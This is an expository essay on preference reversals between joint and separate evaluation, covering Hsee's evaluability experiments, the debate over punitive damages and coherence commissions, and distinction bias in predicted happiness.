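# Joint or Separate Evaluation: Which Yields the Better Moral Judgment

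## Two ways of judging the same case, and why they disagree (1992–1999)

In joint evaluation, a person judges two or more options, people, policies or acts side by side. In separate evaluation, which some authors call single evaluation, a person judges one without seeing the others. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have found many reversals, in which people who see both options rate one higher, but people who each see only one option rate the other higher. A reversal may cost a shopper a few dollars, but when the judgment concerns a fair settlement or the worth of saving lives, it leaves two answers to a moral question. Psychologists and legal scholars have disagreed for more than twenty years about which answer deserves more trust. Companies that train AI systems on human judgments now face a version of this problem when they decide whether to show a rater one response or two.

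The standard example is about shopping rather than morality. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine that they were music majors looking for a music dictionary in a used book store, with between $10 and $50 to spend. One dictionary had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other had 10,000 entries and looked like new. Students who saw both offered an average of $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the intact one. Students who saw only one offered an average of $20 if it was the larger dictionary and $24 if it was the intact one.

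Each student received one of three questionnaires at random. One described both dictionaries, and each of the other two described a single dictionary as the only one in the store. Students in the two separate groups could not compare the dictionaries, so the ranking in separate evaluation comes only from the experimenter's comparison of the groups' averages. All the students were asked how much they would pay, and the only difference was whether they saw one dictionary or both. In an older kind of preference reversal, the question itself changes, and people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another.

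To measure a reversal, Hsee compared the gap between the two prices in joint evaluation with the gap in separate evaluation. Write A for the larger dictionary and B for the intact one, J for an average price in joint evaluation and S for an average price in separate evaluation. The test statistic is

t = [(J(A) − J(B)) − (S(A) − S(B))] / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂ + v₃/n₃)

where v and n are the variance and the number of people in the joint group and in each of the two separate groups. (In the joint group, where each person gives two prices, the variance is that of the difference between them.) With the dictionaries the top line comes to (27 − 19) − (20 − 24), or $12. Hsee obtained t = 4.56, far more than chance would readily produce.

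### Why an attribute counts for less alone

Hsee explains the disagreement by evaluability, meaning how easily a person can tell whether a value of an attribute is good or bad without a comparison. Most students know that more entries are better but have no idea whether 10,000 is a lot, while a torn cover looks bad at once. A student who sees only one dictionary therefore learns little from the number of entries and bases the price on the cover. A student who sees both can tell that one has twice as many entries as the other, and so gives entries more weight. The comparison adds much less to the student's judgment of the cover, which was already easy to evaluate. If the student cares enough about entries, the larger dictionary is now valued more highly.

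An attribute can be hard to evaluate even when a person understands it perfectly. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of a traveller who learns that a hotel room abroad costs $50. The traveller knows what $50 is worth but can't tell whether the price is good without knowing what rooms cost there. The traveller lacks information about the scale, namely its average, its best and worst values, and its spread.

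Hsee and colleagues tested this with a single attribute. They asked 294 students to rate, from 0 to 10, the potential of a foreign applicant named Jane who had taken an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one score: 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400. Students who knew nothing about the distribution gave almost the same rating whatever the score, from 5.13 for the lowest to 5.84 for the highest. Others learned that the average was 1,250, and their ratings depended mainly on which side of it the score fell. They gave 4.56 and 4.71 to the two scores below the average and 6.40 and 6.84 to the two above. A last group learned that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400. Their ratings rose from 3.04 for the lowest score to 8.30 for the highest, and the ratings for any two scores differed reliably. A 300-point difference in exam score therefore changed the rating by about 0.7 among students without information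 and by more than 5 among those who knew the range.

When options differ on two attributes, the hypothesis predicts the direction of a reversal. The option that is better on the hard-to-evaluate attribute should do better in joint evaluation, and the other option should do better in separate evaluation. Hsee tested this with 112 students, who played the owner of a consulting firm hiring a programmer to use a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students rated how clear an idea they had of what each figure meant, on a scale from 1 to 4, and gave grades 3.7 and KY programs 2.1.

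A further experiment, with 202 students, tested the cause more directly. One CD player had 0.003% sound distortion but held only 5 discs, while the other had 0.01% distortion and held 20. Half the students learned only that less distortion was better. The rest also learned that distortion in players on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. The table gives the average offers. In each pair, the option on the left is better on the attribute that is hard to judge alone.

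| Pair | Joint evaluation | Separate evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries: 20,000 entries, torn / 10,000 entries, intact | $27 / $19 | $20 / $24 |
| Programmers: 70 programs, grade 3.0 / 10 programs, grade 4.9 | $33,200 / $31,200 | $26,800 / $32,700 |
| CD players, range of distortion unknown: low distortion / 20 discs | $228 / $204 | $212 / $256 |
| CD players, range of distortion known: low distortion / 20 discs | $222 / $186 | $222 / $177 |

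Adding one sentence about the market range removed the reversal by changing the separate judgments to agree with the joint ones. Hsee also did the opposite with televisions, creating a reversal by telling students that the warranty number meant months. No reversal appeared when the ratings for picture clarity and warranty were both bare numbers.

The evidence is stronger for a shift in weight than for a full change of rank. In each of the four experiments in Hsee's paper, the shift between modes is large and reliable where the hypothesis predicts it, but one of the two preferences that make up the reversal misses the usual threshold of significance. This is the preference in separate evaluation for the dictionaries (p = .1) and the televisions (p = .12), and the preference in joint evaluation for the programmers (p = .1) and the CD players (p = .06). Later accounts tend to omit this. *The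 affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) describes the separate offers for the intact dictionary as much higher than those for the torn one, although the difference was only four dollars (p = .1).

The same mechanism affects judgments about saving lives. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which people rated their support for an airport-safety measure from 0 to 20, each seeing one version. A measure expected to save 150 lives scored 10.4, while one expected to save 98% of 150 lives scored 13.6, and even 85% of 150 lives scored 10.9. People can tell that 98% is very good because the maximum is 100%, but they have nothing to compare 150 lives with. Hsee and colleagues give the same explanation for an earlier survey, in which people offered $80 a year to save 2,000 migrating birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Each respondent saw only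 one of these numbers of birds. Hsee and colleagues predicted that the numbers would matter more to people who saw all of them. The survey had no such group, but they cite other work in which people who valued several goods of different sizes responded much more to size.

### A dispute between neighbours

Hsee and colleagues credit the original demonstration of a reversal to *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, 1992), which has a moral side. Participants took the part of one of two neighbours who had to divide either the proceeds or the tax bill from a vacant lot between their houses, and they judged possible settlements. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each side $500. When participants saw these two together and said which was more acceptable, 75% picked the larger, unequal payoff, but when they rated settlements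 one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher.

Evaluability readily explains this. Someone who sees only the $600 settlement cannot tell whether $600 is a good result for a dispute of this kind, but can easily see that the neighbour gets more. Comparing it with the $500 settlement makes the extra $100 apparent. In 1998 Bazerman and two other co-authors proposed a rival account, in which people want to be treated equally but think they should attend to the money. Judging a case alone leaves them freer to follow what they want, while comparing cases strengthens their sense of what they should do. Hsee and colleagues objected that nobody can say in advance which attribute of a programmer is the "should", and that the account does not explain why a sentence about distortion ranges eliminates a reversal. They conceded that it might still be right about money against fairness.

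Two features of the design complicate the result. People chose in joint evaluation but rated in separate evaluation, so the question changed along with the mode. Hsee's dictionary study avoided this problem. The 71% figure also compares ratings that the same person gave to different settlements, one after another, so participants could remember earlier offers when they rated later ones. Such memory should have pulled the separate ratings towards the joint choices, which makes the reversal more impressive.

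It is less clear which of the two judgments is the moral one. Preferring the equal split may reflect fairness, but it may also reflect resentment, since the participants were playing the neighbour who would get less under the unequal settlement. That settlement leaves both neighbours richer than the equal one does, so a person who cares about the welfare of both has a reason other than greed to prefer it.

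### The lone case and its implied norm

Separate evaluation is rarely completely separate. Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum. At the separate end, each person sees one option and never learns of another. Closer to the middle, one person sees several options at different times, as participants in the neighbour study did. House hunters are in a similar position when they view homes as they come on the market and remember the ones they saw last month.

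People who judge one thing alone still compare it with something. According to Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's 1986 norm theory, they compare it with what they think of as normal for its category. Hsee told one group of students that a friend had given them a $45 wool scarf, near the top of the store's $5 to $50 range for scarves. He told another group that a friend had given them a $55 wool coat, near the bottom of the store's $50 to $500 range for coats. Although the coat cost more, the students in the scarf group judged their friend more generous than those in the coat group did.

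Public causes work the same way. In a study by Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade, people who saw only one problem each treated cyanide fishing in the coral reefs of Asia as more important than multiple myeloma, a cancer, among the elderly. People who saw both put the cancer first. The researchers' interpretation was that people who saw one problem compared it with others in its category, and the cancer is a minor human health problem while cyanide fishing is a serious ecological one. Only people who saw both had to compare the categories themselves. Six consumer experiments by Hsee and Leclerc, described in Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options*, also suggest that people use an unstated standard. Products better than a natural reference point looked more attractive alone, and products worse than it looked more attractive together.

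The choice between joint and separate evaluation is therefore partly a choice between comparisons. In joint evaluation, the experimenter, the seller or the court picks the comparison, while in separate evaluation the person judging draws it from memory, usually without noticing.

### What would make one judgment better

If two conflicting rankings answer the same question, at least one is wrong, and possibly both, but the reversal doesn't show which. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, pointed out that the experiments as a whole leave open whether either mode is reliable. People may not even have a settled preference for one mode to reveal and the other to distort. Research on reversals led many psychologists to think that people partly build their preferences while answering, a view set out in *The Construction of Preference*.

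In a few experiments, separate evaluation looks plainly mistaken. Hsee (1998) offered students either a dinnerware set of 24 intact pieces or a larger set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. Students who saw only one set offered more for the smaller, while students who saw both offered more for the larger. Bateman, Dent and colleagues (2007), in *The Affect Heuristic and the Attractiveness of Simple Gambles*, found a similar reversal with a 7-in-36 chance of winning £9. When people rated only one gamble on a scale from 0 to 20, the plain version scored 9.28, and a version that added a 5p loss for not winning scored 13.24. When people saw both, the plain version scored 13.09 and the one with the loss scored 9.82. Separate evaluation goes wrong here, but the reversal alone doesn't prove it. The proof depends on accepting that extra pieces do no harm and that losing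 5p is worse than losing nothing. Moral cases seldom rest on premises that everyone accepts so easily. Calling one moral judgment better than another requires a standard, and at least four are available.

A judgment may be better because the judge endorses it on reflection. To test this, researchers could show people both of their answers, give them time, and ask which they stand by. Most buyers of the smaller dinnerware set would presumably change their minds. But this standard favors joint evaluation, because people reflecting on both answers have both options in view. A fairer test would also ask them to imagine meeting each case alone.

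Another standard is whether a judgment fits the person's other judgments. Someone who believes that human illness generally matters more than damage to reefs has reason to distrust a rating that puts cyanide fishing above cancer. Later writers built a coherence test on this idea, asking whether judgments that people made separately still make sense to them when seen together. This is a modest test, since a person's prejudices can be perfectly consistent with one another.

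Hsee and colleagues focused mainly on how people experience the outcomes of their choices. They thought joint evaluation was better in most cases because it makes trade-offs explicit, and they cited a study in which people recalled one decision that had turned out well and one that had turned out badly. The clearest difference in how people had made the two decisions was whether they had considered alternatives. This is suggestive, but people who remember a bad result may also misremember how carelessly they reached it. As a counterexample, Hsee and colleagues described two pairs of loudspeakers at the same price, one attractive and the other ugly but slightly better in sound. A buyer who can hear the difference in the shop chooses the ugly pair, but at home has nothing to compare the sound with and still sees the ugly speakers. Hsee and Jiao Zhang later developed this idea into distinction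 bias, the tendency to overestimate, when comparing options, how much a difference of degree will matter to someone who experiences only one of them. Hsee and colleagues limited the argument to decisions whose main purpose is a good experience. It gives some support to the equal split between the neighbours, because the homeowner who accepts $600 goes on living beside someone who got $800 and never experiences the $500 settlement. Where a right or a promise is at stake, how the outcome feels may not be what matters.

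A judgment may also be better because it ignores irrelevant features. In another of Hsee's experiments, people who saw only one serving of ice cream offered more for 7 ounces heaped over the top of a small cup than for 8 ounces in a partly filled large cup. Joint evaluation corrected the mistake. This standard works for ice cream because everyone agrees that the amount matters and the size of the cup doesn't. In the neighbours' dispute, people disagree about which features matter. Someone who cares only about the sums will think comparison rightly reduces the influence of the equal split, while someone who values equal treatment will think the extra $100 distracts people from it.

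## The argument that comparison corrects moral judgment (1998–2002)

The fullest early case for comparison in moral matters came from research on juries. An American jury can order a defendant to pay punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish and deter. The jury hears one case, and lawyers may not tell it what other juries have awarded. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and three researchers who study judgment and decision-making, Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Ilana Ritov, argued that judging cases in isolation like this predictably leads to injustice. The Stanford Law Review published the article in 2002 with replies from critics.

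The article rests on the coherence test, applied to penalties that people set one case at a time. The argument has four premises:

1. A person who judges a case alone compares it mainly with other cases of the same kind.
2. Judgments made in this way form a pattern in which lesser wrongs sometimes receive heavier penalties than greater ones.
3. The people who made the judgments would reject this pattern if they saw it.
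4. A pattern of punishments that its own authors would reject is a failure of justice.

A legal system that gathers judgments one case at a time will therefore be unjust, and wider comparison could make it less so. Sunstein and colleagues treated the fourth premise as self-evident and focused on the others.

The first premise comes from norm theory. Most people call an eagle large and a cabin small because they compare the eagle with birds and the cabin with buildings, but nobody concludes that eagles are bigger than cabins. The argument is that outrage adjusts to the category in the same way, with worse effects. A dinner guest who insults the hostess may cause more indignation than an official whose misconduct does far more damage. People also rank physical injury above financial loss but, as with the coral reefs and the cancer, the ranking affects their judgments only when they compare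 the two.

An experiment tested this on 1,035 people eligible for jury service in Travis County, Texas. Each person read about a large company that already owed $500,000 in compensation, and set its punishment either in dollars or on a scale from 0 to 8. They then read about a second company, said whether it deserved less, the same or more punishment than the first, and set its punishment too. One case in each pair involved a physical injury and the other a financial loss. In one pair, a five-year-old suffered lasting damage to her respiratory system after opening pills whose cap was falsely labelled childproof, and a carmaker sold a leasing company 1,000 repainted cars as new. Averaged over three injury cases, the median award was $1 million when people judged the injury first and $2.25 million when they judged it after a financial case. The 0-to-8 ratings for the injury cases also rose.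 Awards in the financial cases did not change significantly.

This is good evidence that comparison changes the award, but much weaker evidence that people would reject what they had decided alone, because the two medians came from different people and nobody had the chance to revise the first award. Someone who had already set a high award for the repainted cars could put the injured child first only by setting an even higher one. If people could have changed both awards, some might have lowered the one for the cars instead. Sunstein and colleagues also described a simpler version of the test, which is met if the ranking of two cases changes when people compare them directly. It is easier to show that a ranking changes than that people reject their earlier judgments, but the argument about injustice depends on people rejecting them.

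### Turning outrage into dollars

Penalties can also look senseless for a reason that has little to do with comparison. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, had found that people eligible for jury service largely agreed about how outrageous a defendant's conduct was and how severe the punishment should be. Their dollar awards were far more erratic. The 2001 article called this the translation problem and described it with a formula:

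award in dollars = outrageousness of the conduct × severity of the harm × translation factor

Outrageousness and severity together determine how much a person wants to punish. The translation factor converts that wish into money, and jurors have almost no guidance on what it should be. Suppose two juries agree that case A deserves 10 units of punishment and case B deserves 5. If the jury hearing A awards $100,000 per unit and the jury hearing B awards $1 million per unit, the defendant in A pays $1 million and the defendant in B pays $5 million, although both juries think A is worse.

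Psychologists see the same thing when they let people rate the brightness of lights with any numbers they like. One person might rate two lights 10 and 2, while another rates them 40 and 8. Both find the first light five times as bright as the second, but they started from different numbers. Researchers usually fix this by assigning a number to one reference light. Discussion did not fix it for mock juries, which even after deliberating sometimes gave awards in the same case that differed by a factor of 100 or more.

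The two problems need different remedies. An agreed scale would help jurors turn outrage into dollars even if they never compared an injury with a fraud. Comparing an injury with a fraud might put the two in the right order, but would not settle how much to award for either. In *Problematic perhaps, but not irrational*, a reply to the article, the legal scholar Mark Kelman pointed out that jurors who translate the same outrage into different sums disagree with one another, but that none of them is incoherent for that reason. Both juries in the example would dislike the overall result, but neither produced it. The claim that people would reject their own pattern therefore depends on the effect of missing comparisons. The shift in the 0-to-8 ratings is important here because it occurred without any translation into dollars.

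### Coherence commissions

Sunstein and colleagues rejected the obvious response of showing juries some other cases. No jury could study every kind of wrong, and any small selection would be arbitrary and open to manipulation, since a lawyer could choose a comparison that raised or lowered the award. For example, the deaths of buffaloes seem minor beside human deaths but serious beside damage to plants. They wanted global evaluation, in which the judge considers the whole range of relevant cases, and they thought only institutions could manage it.

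They proposed "coherence commissions", public bodies that would check whether decisions fit together, or at least correct the worst anomalies. For fines under federal regulations, they suggested a Civil Penalties Commission modelled on the US Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for federal judges. The new commission would publish the penalties the law allows alongside those that agencies impose, and issue guidelines, perhaps binding ones, subject to review by Congress. The model was imperfect, because the Sentencing Commission had built on past sentences and had avoided comparing different kinds of crime. Stephen Breyer, a former member, explained that people disagree when they try to rank all crimes by the punishment they deserve.

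The authors had some evidence that publishing comparisons changes debate. In 1986 an official at the Office of Management and Budget compiled a table of what various safety rules cost for each death they prevented. In a later version, the figures ran from $100,000 for a ban on unvented space heaters to $110.7 million for a ban on asbestos, and some rules cost even more. The table came to dominate many discussions of regulation. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objected that the figures depended on contestable values and that two risks of equal size may deserve different treatment if people accept only one of them voluntarily.

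For damages, Sunstein and colleagues considered giving judges more power to raise or lower awards, or replacing awards with a fixed schedule. Texas already had a schedule for wildlife. Officials scored each species from 0 to 3 on eight criteria, such as scarcity, recreation and ecological role, then adjusted the total for public demand and converted it to dollars. The schedule valued a whooping crane at $7,100.50, a loggerhead turtle at $1,050.50 and an elk at $1. Anyone can look up the criteria and dispute them, which is an advantage over a jury's unexplained number. But the elk's value suggests that a consistent method doesn't guarantee sensible results. Sunstein and colleagues conceded that penalties could be perfectly consistent with one another and all be three times too high. They also preferred some incoherence to a coherent system shaped by biased officials or interest groups.

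### Why the wider judgment should count for more

Kelman agreed that people's judgments shift with the cases they have in mind, but denied that a shift reveals a mistake. A ruler can show that two circles are the same size when one looks bigger because smaller circles surround it, but nothing similar can measure how angry a person should be. Writing soon after the attacks of September 11, Kelman noted that many people had stopped minding when a child cheated at school or a garage overcharged them, because these things seemed trivial compared with the attacks. He called this a temporary madness and thought it would be strange to count it as heightened rationality. He also thought that someone who answers every misfortune with "It's not cancer" responds less reasonably than other people. He argued that even if wide judgments are more stable than narrow ones, that does not make the narrow ones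 irrational.

Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2002) replied in *Is Incoherence Outrageous?* that they had never thought the wider view was always better. They had suggested only that most people, in most conditions, prefer it and are more confident in the judgments they reach with it. The Texas experiment did not measure preference or confidence.

Their remarks about dollars supply a better defence of comparison. "Large" can mean large for a bird, but a centimetre is the same length whatever is being measured. A million dollars is likewise the same sum whatever the offence, so a juror who awards it cannot mean a million "for a fraud". A parent angry at a child need not compare the offence with those outside the family. But a court takes money from strangers under common rules, and it should be able to tell an injured child's parents why the carmaker has to pay more than the defendant in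 their case. Equal treatment is therefore a reason to compare public punishments, though not private anger, and it would hold even if people felt less sure of their judgments after comparing.

Equal treatment does not determine which judgment should change. A person who finds the two awards absurd together could raise the award for the child, lower the award for the cars, or do both. The philosopher John Rawls coined the term reflective equilibrium for the state people reach by adjusting particular judgments and general principles until they fit, and the method does not automatically favor the latest judgment. In the Texas experiment, the injury awards rose while the financial awards stayed the same, so companies would pay more in total, but coherence alone cannot settle whether they should.

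Someone may also keep both judgments after finding a difference between the cases that justifies them. This possibility weakens the article's most striking example, which contrasts a maximum fine of $7,000 for a serious breach of federal workplace safety rules with one of $25,000 for illegally importing a wild bird. Coglianese (2002), in *Bounded Evaluation*, showed that the $25,000 fine is for people who knowingly break the rules or import birds as a business, while the $7,000 fine is for employers who break the rules unintentionally.

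| Maximum civil fine | Unintentional violation | Knowing or willful violation |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety rules | $7,000 | $70,000 |
| Wild Bird Conservation Act | $500 | $25,000 |

With this correction, the workplace fine is higher in both columns. Employers may also face workers' compensation claims and lawsuits, and the safety agency can seek an order closing the workplace. The appendix to Sunstein and colleagues' article lists both the $500 bird fine and workplace fines of up to $70,000, but their discussion compares $7,000 with $25,000. Coglianese concluded that people who consider one factor at a time when judging a case will probably do the same when comparing cases. Sunstein and colleagues answered that it was implausible that the penalties reflected considered judgments about all these factors. They may well be right about how the penalties arose, but a pattern can be defensible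 even if nobody planned it.

Actual punitive awards were also more orderly than the theory suggested. *Reconciling experimental incoherence with real-world coherence in punitive damages*, by Eisenberg, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Martin Wells, reported that juries seldom award punitive damages and that the awards are strongly related to compensation. It argued that if incoherence were as scandalous as Sunstein and colleagues claimed, the legal system should be close to collapse. Sunstein and colleagues had a good answer, which was that compensation tends to be larger in fraud cases than in injury cases, so punitive awards that follow compensation will be predictably, and perhaps absurdly, higher for fraud. New data in the critics' reply gave this answer some support. Judges, who see many kinds of case, awarded more in punitive damages relative to compensation when the case involved bodily injury,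 while juries used about the same ratio whether or not it did. *Variability in Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, Heise and Wells, 2010) again found no support for the worry that awards are unpredictable, which counts against the translation problem more than against the argument about comparison.

Their answer about collapse fit their own argument less well. Sunstein and colleagues said the public doesn't protest because people are "not greatly exercised" by incoherence across categories, even when someone points it out. The original argument depends on people rejecting the pattern once they see it. The two statements are compatible, since a person can think a pattern wrong without being outraged by it. But Sunstein and colleagues had defined failing the coherence test partly by whether people feel a need to change their judgments, and public indifference is poor evidence that they do.

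The authors themselves reported another drawback of wider comparison. In their studies, people of different incomes, races and ages ranked personal injury cases in much the same order, but agreement was lower when the cases involved different kinds of harm. Most people put rape above assault and assault above libel, but it is much harder to say whether the loss of four fingers is worse than the death of 10,000 migratory birds. The authors expected social groups to disagree about such comparisons. Shareholders, for example, might give more weight to securities fraud, and members of minorities to racial discrimination.

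A jury that stays within one category may therefore represent its community better than a jury that ranks across categories. Members of the community might all reject the existing pattern of penalties and still fail to agree on a replacement. There is still a good argument for correcting penalties that almost everyone finds absurd, a goal Sunstein and colleagues called realistic, but there is little support for a complete ranking of wrongs. A commission that attempted one would have to choose among citizens' coherent rankings on some ground other than coherence.

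### Kahneman in 2011 and Sunstein in 2024

Kahneman brought the argument to a wide readership in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). He argued that broader frames generally lead to more rational judgments and that joint evaluation is the broader frame. A case judged alone often produces an emotional reaction from System 1, but comparing cases requires System 2, so Kahneman presumed that joint judgments would be more stable.

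The LitCharts study guide to *Thinking, Fast and Slow* recounts one of Kahneman's examples, in which a robber shoots a man in a store and the man loses the use of an arm. Most people who compare two versions of the story say that compensation should not depend on whether this was the man's regular store. People who read only one version award more if he rarely visited the store, because they can easily imagine him shopping elsewhere. This example supports joint evaluation better than those of the carmaker and the child, since hardly anyone who sees both versions thinks the choice of store should matter. It also complicates the original theory, because the two versions involve the same kind of harm, and Sunstein and colleagues had expected such cases to pass the coherence test.

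Kahneman warned that people should distrust joint evaluation when whoever controls what they see has an interest in what they choose, as a salesperson does. He treated this as an exception to a general presumption in favor of comparison. The exception could apply to most comparisons in a courtroom, because the lawyers on both sides would want to pick them. A pair chosen without such a motive can also mislead, as the buffalo example suggests.

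*The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024), which is partly a tribute to Kahneman, restates the central claim that because outrage depends on the category, people in the legal system might well produce patterns they would reject if they saw them. It does not return to coherence commissions. In 2018 Sunstein had written that neither joint nor separate evaluation is reliable. The two positions are consistent, since the incoherence of separate judgments does not make joint judgments trustworthy.

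Sunstein also criticized outrage on grounds unrelated to coherence. On the economic theory of deterrence, penalties should be higher when wrongdoers are more likely to escape, so that the expected penalty is still enough to deter them. In one experiment he ran with co-authors, telling people how likely the authorities were to detect a wrong did not change the punitive damages they chose. In another, people considered the policy directly, and a strong majority disapproved of judges who reduced penalties because detection was likely and of officials who increased them because it was unlikely. Someone who thinks punishment should aim at deterrence therefore cannot rely on what the public would endorse after a wider look, and has to argue that the public is mistaken.

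## The argument that comparison exaggerates small differences (2004–2021)

The coherence test checks people's judgments only against their other judgments. In *Distinction Bias* (2004), Hsee and Zhang instead checked judgments against the happiness of the person who ends up with an option. They argued that judgments made by comparing options often fail this check, because people usually compare options when they choose but afterwards live with one outcome and seldom think about the others. A difference that looked important during the choice may then have no effect on how they feel.

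Hsee and Zhang give the example of a person choosing between an interesting job that pays $60,000 a year and a tedious one that pays $70,000. While choosing, the person can easily see the $10,000 difference. A year later, the person has only one salary and nothing to compare it with, but still notices every day whether the work is dull. Hsee and Zhang predicted that people overestimate how much happier the extra money will make them, judge the effect of the tedium more accurately, and so may take the wrong job. Someone might likewise choose a 4,000-square-foot house an hour's drive from work over a 3,000-square-foot one within walking distance.

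This is a more serious charge than a reversal. In Kahneman and others' terms, a reversal is only an internal inconsistency, while a substantive inconsistency is a failure to choose what is best for oneself. Showing such a failure requires some measure of what is best. If happiness is the measure, and people who compare keep choosing the option that makes them less happy, then comparison is at fault.

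### The two curves

The theory uses two curves to relate a person's happiness to an attribute such as salary or floor space. In joint evaluation, the curve is steep and smooth because the person can see how much better each value is than the others. In separate evaluation, the person sees only one value and can usually tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good or how bad. The curve therefore jumps at a reference point, the value that divides good from bad in that person's mind, and is nearly flat on either side. For example, most people like winning money in a casino and dislike losing it, but without a comparison the amount affects them much less.

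Let J(x) be the happiness that a person predicts for value x while comparing, and S(x) the happiness of a person who has x alone. If x₂ is better than x₁, comparison overpredicts the difference when

J(x₂) − J(x₁) > S(x₂) − S(x₁)

Suppose the reference point is zero. Between 2 and 4, the separate curve hardly rises while the joint curve climbs steadily, so the inequality holds. Between −1 and +1, the separate curve jumps, and the joint curve may well rise less. Hsee and Zhang call a difference quantitative if both values lie on the same side of the reference point, and qualitative if they lie on opposite sides. Distinction bias is the overprediction of quantitative differences. They thought people making comparisons might even underpredict a qualitative difference if the two values were close together relative to the other values being compared, but expected this to be less common.

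A single attribute can produce both kinds of difference. An investor who knows that the market returned 11% will regard a return of 2% as bad and one of 20% as good, although both are gains. The theory may be too flexible, since a researcher who chose the reference point after seeing the ratings could explain almost any result. Tests are fairest when the reference point is obvious beforehand, such as the line between selling nothing and selling something.

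### Poems, words and grades

Hsee and Zhang asked 249 American students to imagine that they wrote poems as a hobby and were trying to sell a book of them on campus. One group compared four scenarios, in which 0, 80, 160 or 240 people had bought the book, and predicted how they would feel in each. Four other groups each read one scenario, imagined that it had happened, and rated their feelings. Everyone used a scale from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy).

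In another study, with 360 students, one group compared four tasks: reading 10 or 25 negative words, such as "hatred", or 10 or 25 positive words, such as "love". They predicted how each task would make them feel. Four other groups each did one of the tasks and then reported their feelings. The table gives the average ratings from both studies.

| Scenario or task | Joint evaluation | Separate evaluation |
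|---|---|---|
| No books sold | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 books sold | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 books sold | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 books sold | 8.54 | 7.86 |
| 25 negative words | 3.33 | 4.64 |
| 10 negative words | 4.00 | 4.62 |
| 10 positive words | 6.03 | 6.69 |
| 25 positive words | 6.73 | 6.27 |

Going from 80 sales to 240 raised the joint ratings by 5.20 points and the separate ratings by only 0.72, an increase that could easily be chance. The larger effect in joint ratings is the distinction bias. Going from no sales to 80 raised the joint ratings by 1.68 points and the separate ratings by 4.96. The students who compared therefore also badly underestimated how much better a modest success is than a failure, at least judged by how people felt with one scenario. Next to 240 sales, 80 looked disappointing, and its joint rating falls on the unhappy half of the scale.

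The poem study has two limits. Nobody sold any poems, so both groups were imagining their feelings. The groups may also have used the scale differently. A student rating four scenarios on a nine-point scale will probably spread the ratings out, while a student rating one scenario may circle 7 to mean happy by the standards of a campus poet. Part of the gap between the curves could therefore reflect how students used the scale rather than how they felt.

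The word study addresses the first limit, because the students in separate evaluation did the task. Students who compared the lists expected 25 negative words to feel worse than 10, by 0.67 points, and 25 positive words to feel better than 10, by 0.70 points. Students who read the lists reported no reliable difference in either case. The students who compared lists expected a difference of 2.03 points between 10 negative and 10 positive words, close to the 2.07 points found among those who read them.

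The comparers had only imagined reading the lists, so their error could have come from inexperience. To test this, Hsee and Zhang had four more groups predict their feelings about one list each. These predictions resembled the readers' reports more than the comparers' predictions did, which suggests that the comparison caused the error.

Comparison does not exaggerate differences in an attribute that people can easily judge on its own. When Hsee and Zhang repeated the poem study with a professor's grade for the book (A, B, C or D) in place of its sales, the two curves practically coincided. Students have seen enough grades to know how good a B is without looking at an A. Hsee and Zhang thought such attributes were rare, but they cited earlier research in which experts' preferences changed less from one situation to another than novices' did. A nurse who sees pain scores every day may be able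 to judge one of them alone as well as a student judges a grade.

### The larger chocolate

The most important experiment involved a choice as well as a prediction. Hsee and Zhang offered 243 students at a university on the east coast of China two combinations of a task and a reward. One was to write about a personal failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate, and the other was to write about a personal success while eating a 5-gram chocolate. The tasks differ in kind and the chocolates only in size, so the theory predicts that choosers will give the chocolate too much weight.

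Some students chose for themselves. Others chose for unidentified students, and were told to make them as happy as possible and that the recipients would never know of the other option. In both groups, 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Two more groups were each given one of the combinations without choosing. On a scale from −4 to +4, students given the failure and the larger chocolate rated their overall experience −0.71 on average, and those given the success and the smaller chocolate rated theirs 2.41. Among students who had chosen for themselves, the averages were 0.09 and 2.61.

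Hsee and Zhang considered several other explanations. One was that the choosers knew which option was more pleasant but picked the other for a different reason, such as getting more for their effort. But when another 33 students predicted which option would make the recipients happier, 66% named the failure with the larger chocolate. Another was that the recipients learned something from the experience that the choosers could not know. But recipients who saw only one option and predicted their overall happiness just before starting gave averages of −0.65 and 2.52, very close to what they later reported.

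The evidence about the chocolate itself is weaker. Students choosing for others predicted that the larger chocolate would give 2.20 points more pleasure than the smaller. Recipients of the larger one actually reported slightly less pleasure, though the difference was not reliable. But everyone who ate the larger chocolate was writing about a failure, and a bad mood may have reduced their enjoyment. The choosers also underestimated the effect of the tasks, predicting a gap of 2.71 points when recipients reported a gap of 4.52. The experiment shows convincingly that most choosers picked the option that made people less happy, but not how much of the mistake came from exaggerating the effect of the chocolate and how much from underestimating the effect of the unpleasant memory.

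Hsee and Zhang found the same pattern with different materials. One episode paired a picture of an ugly adult with a steady noise of 72 decibels, and the other paired a picture of a cute baby with a noise of 78 decibels. Most people who sampled both chose the episode with the quieter noise, but people were happier with the one that showed the baby.

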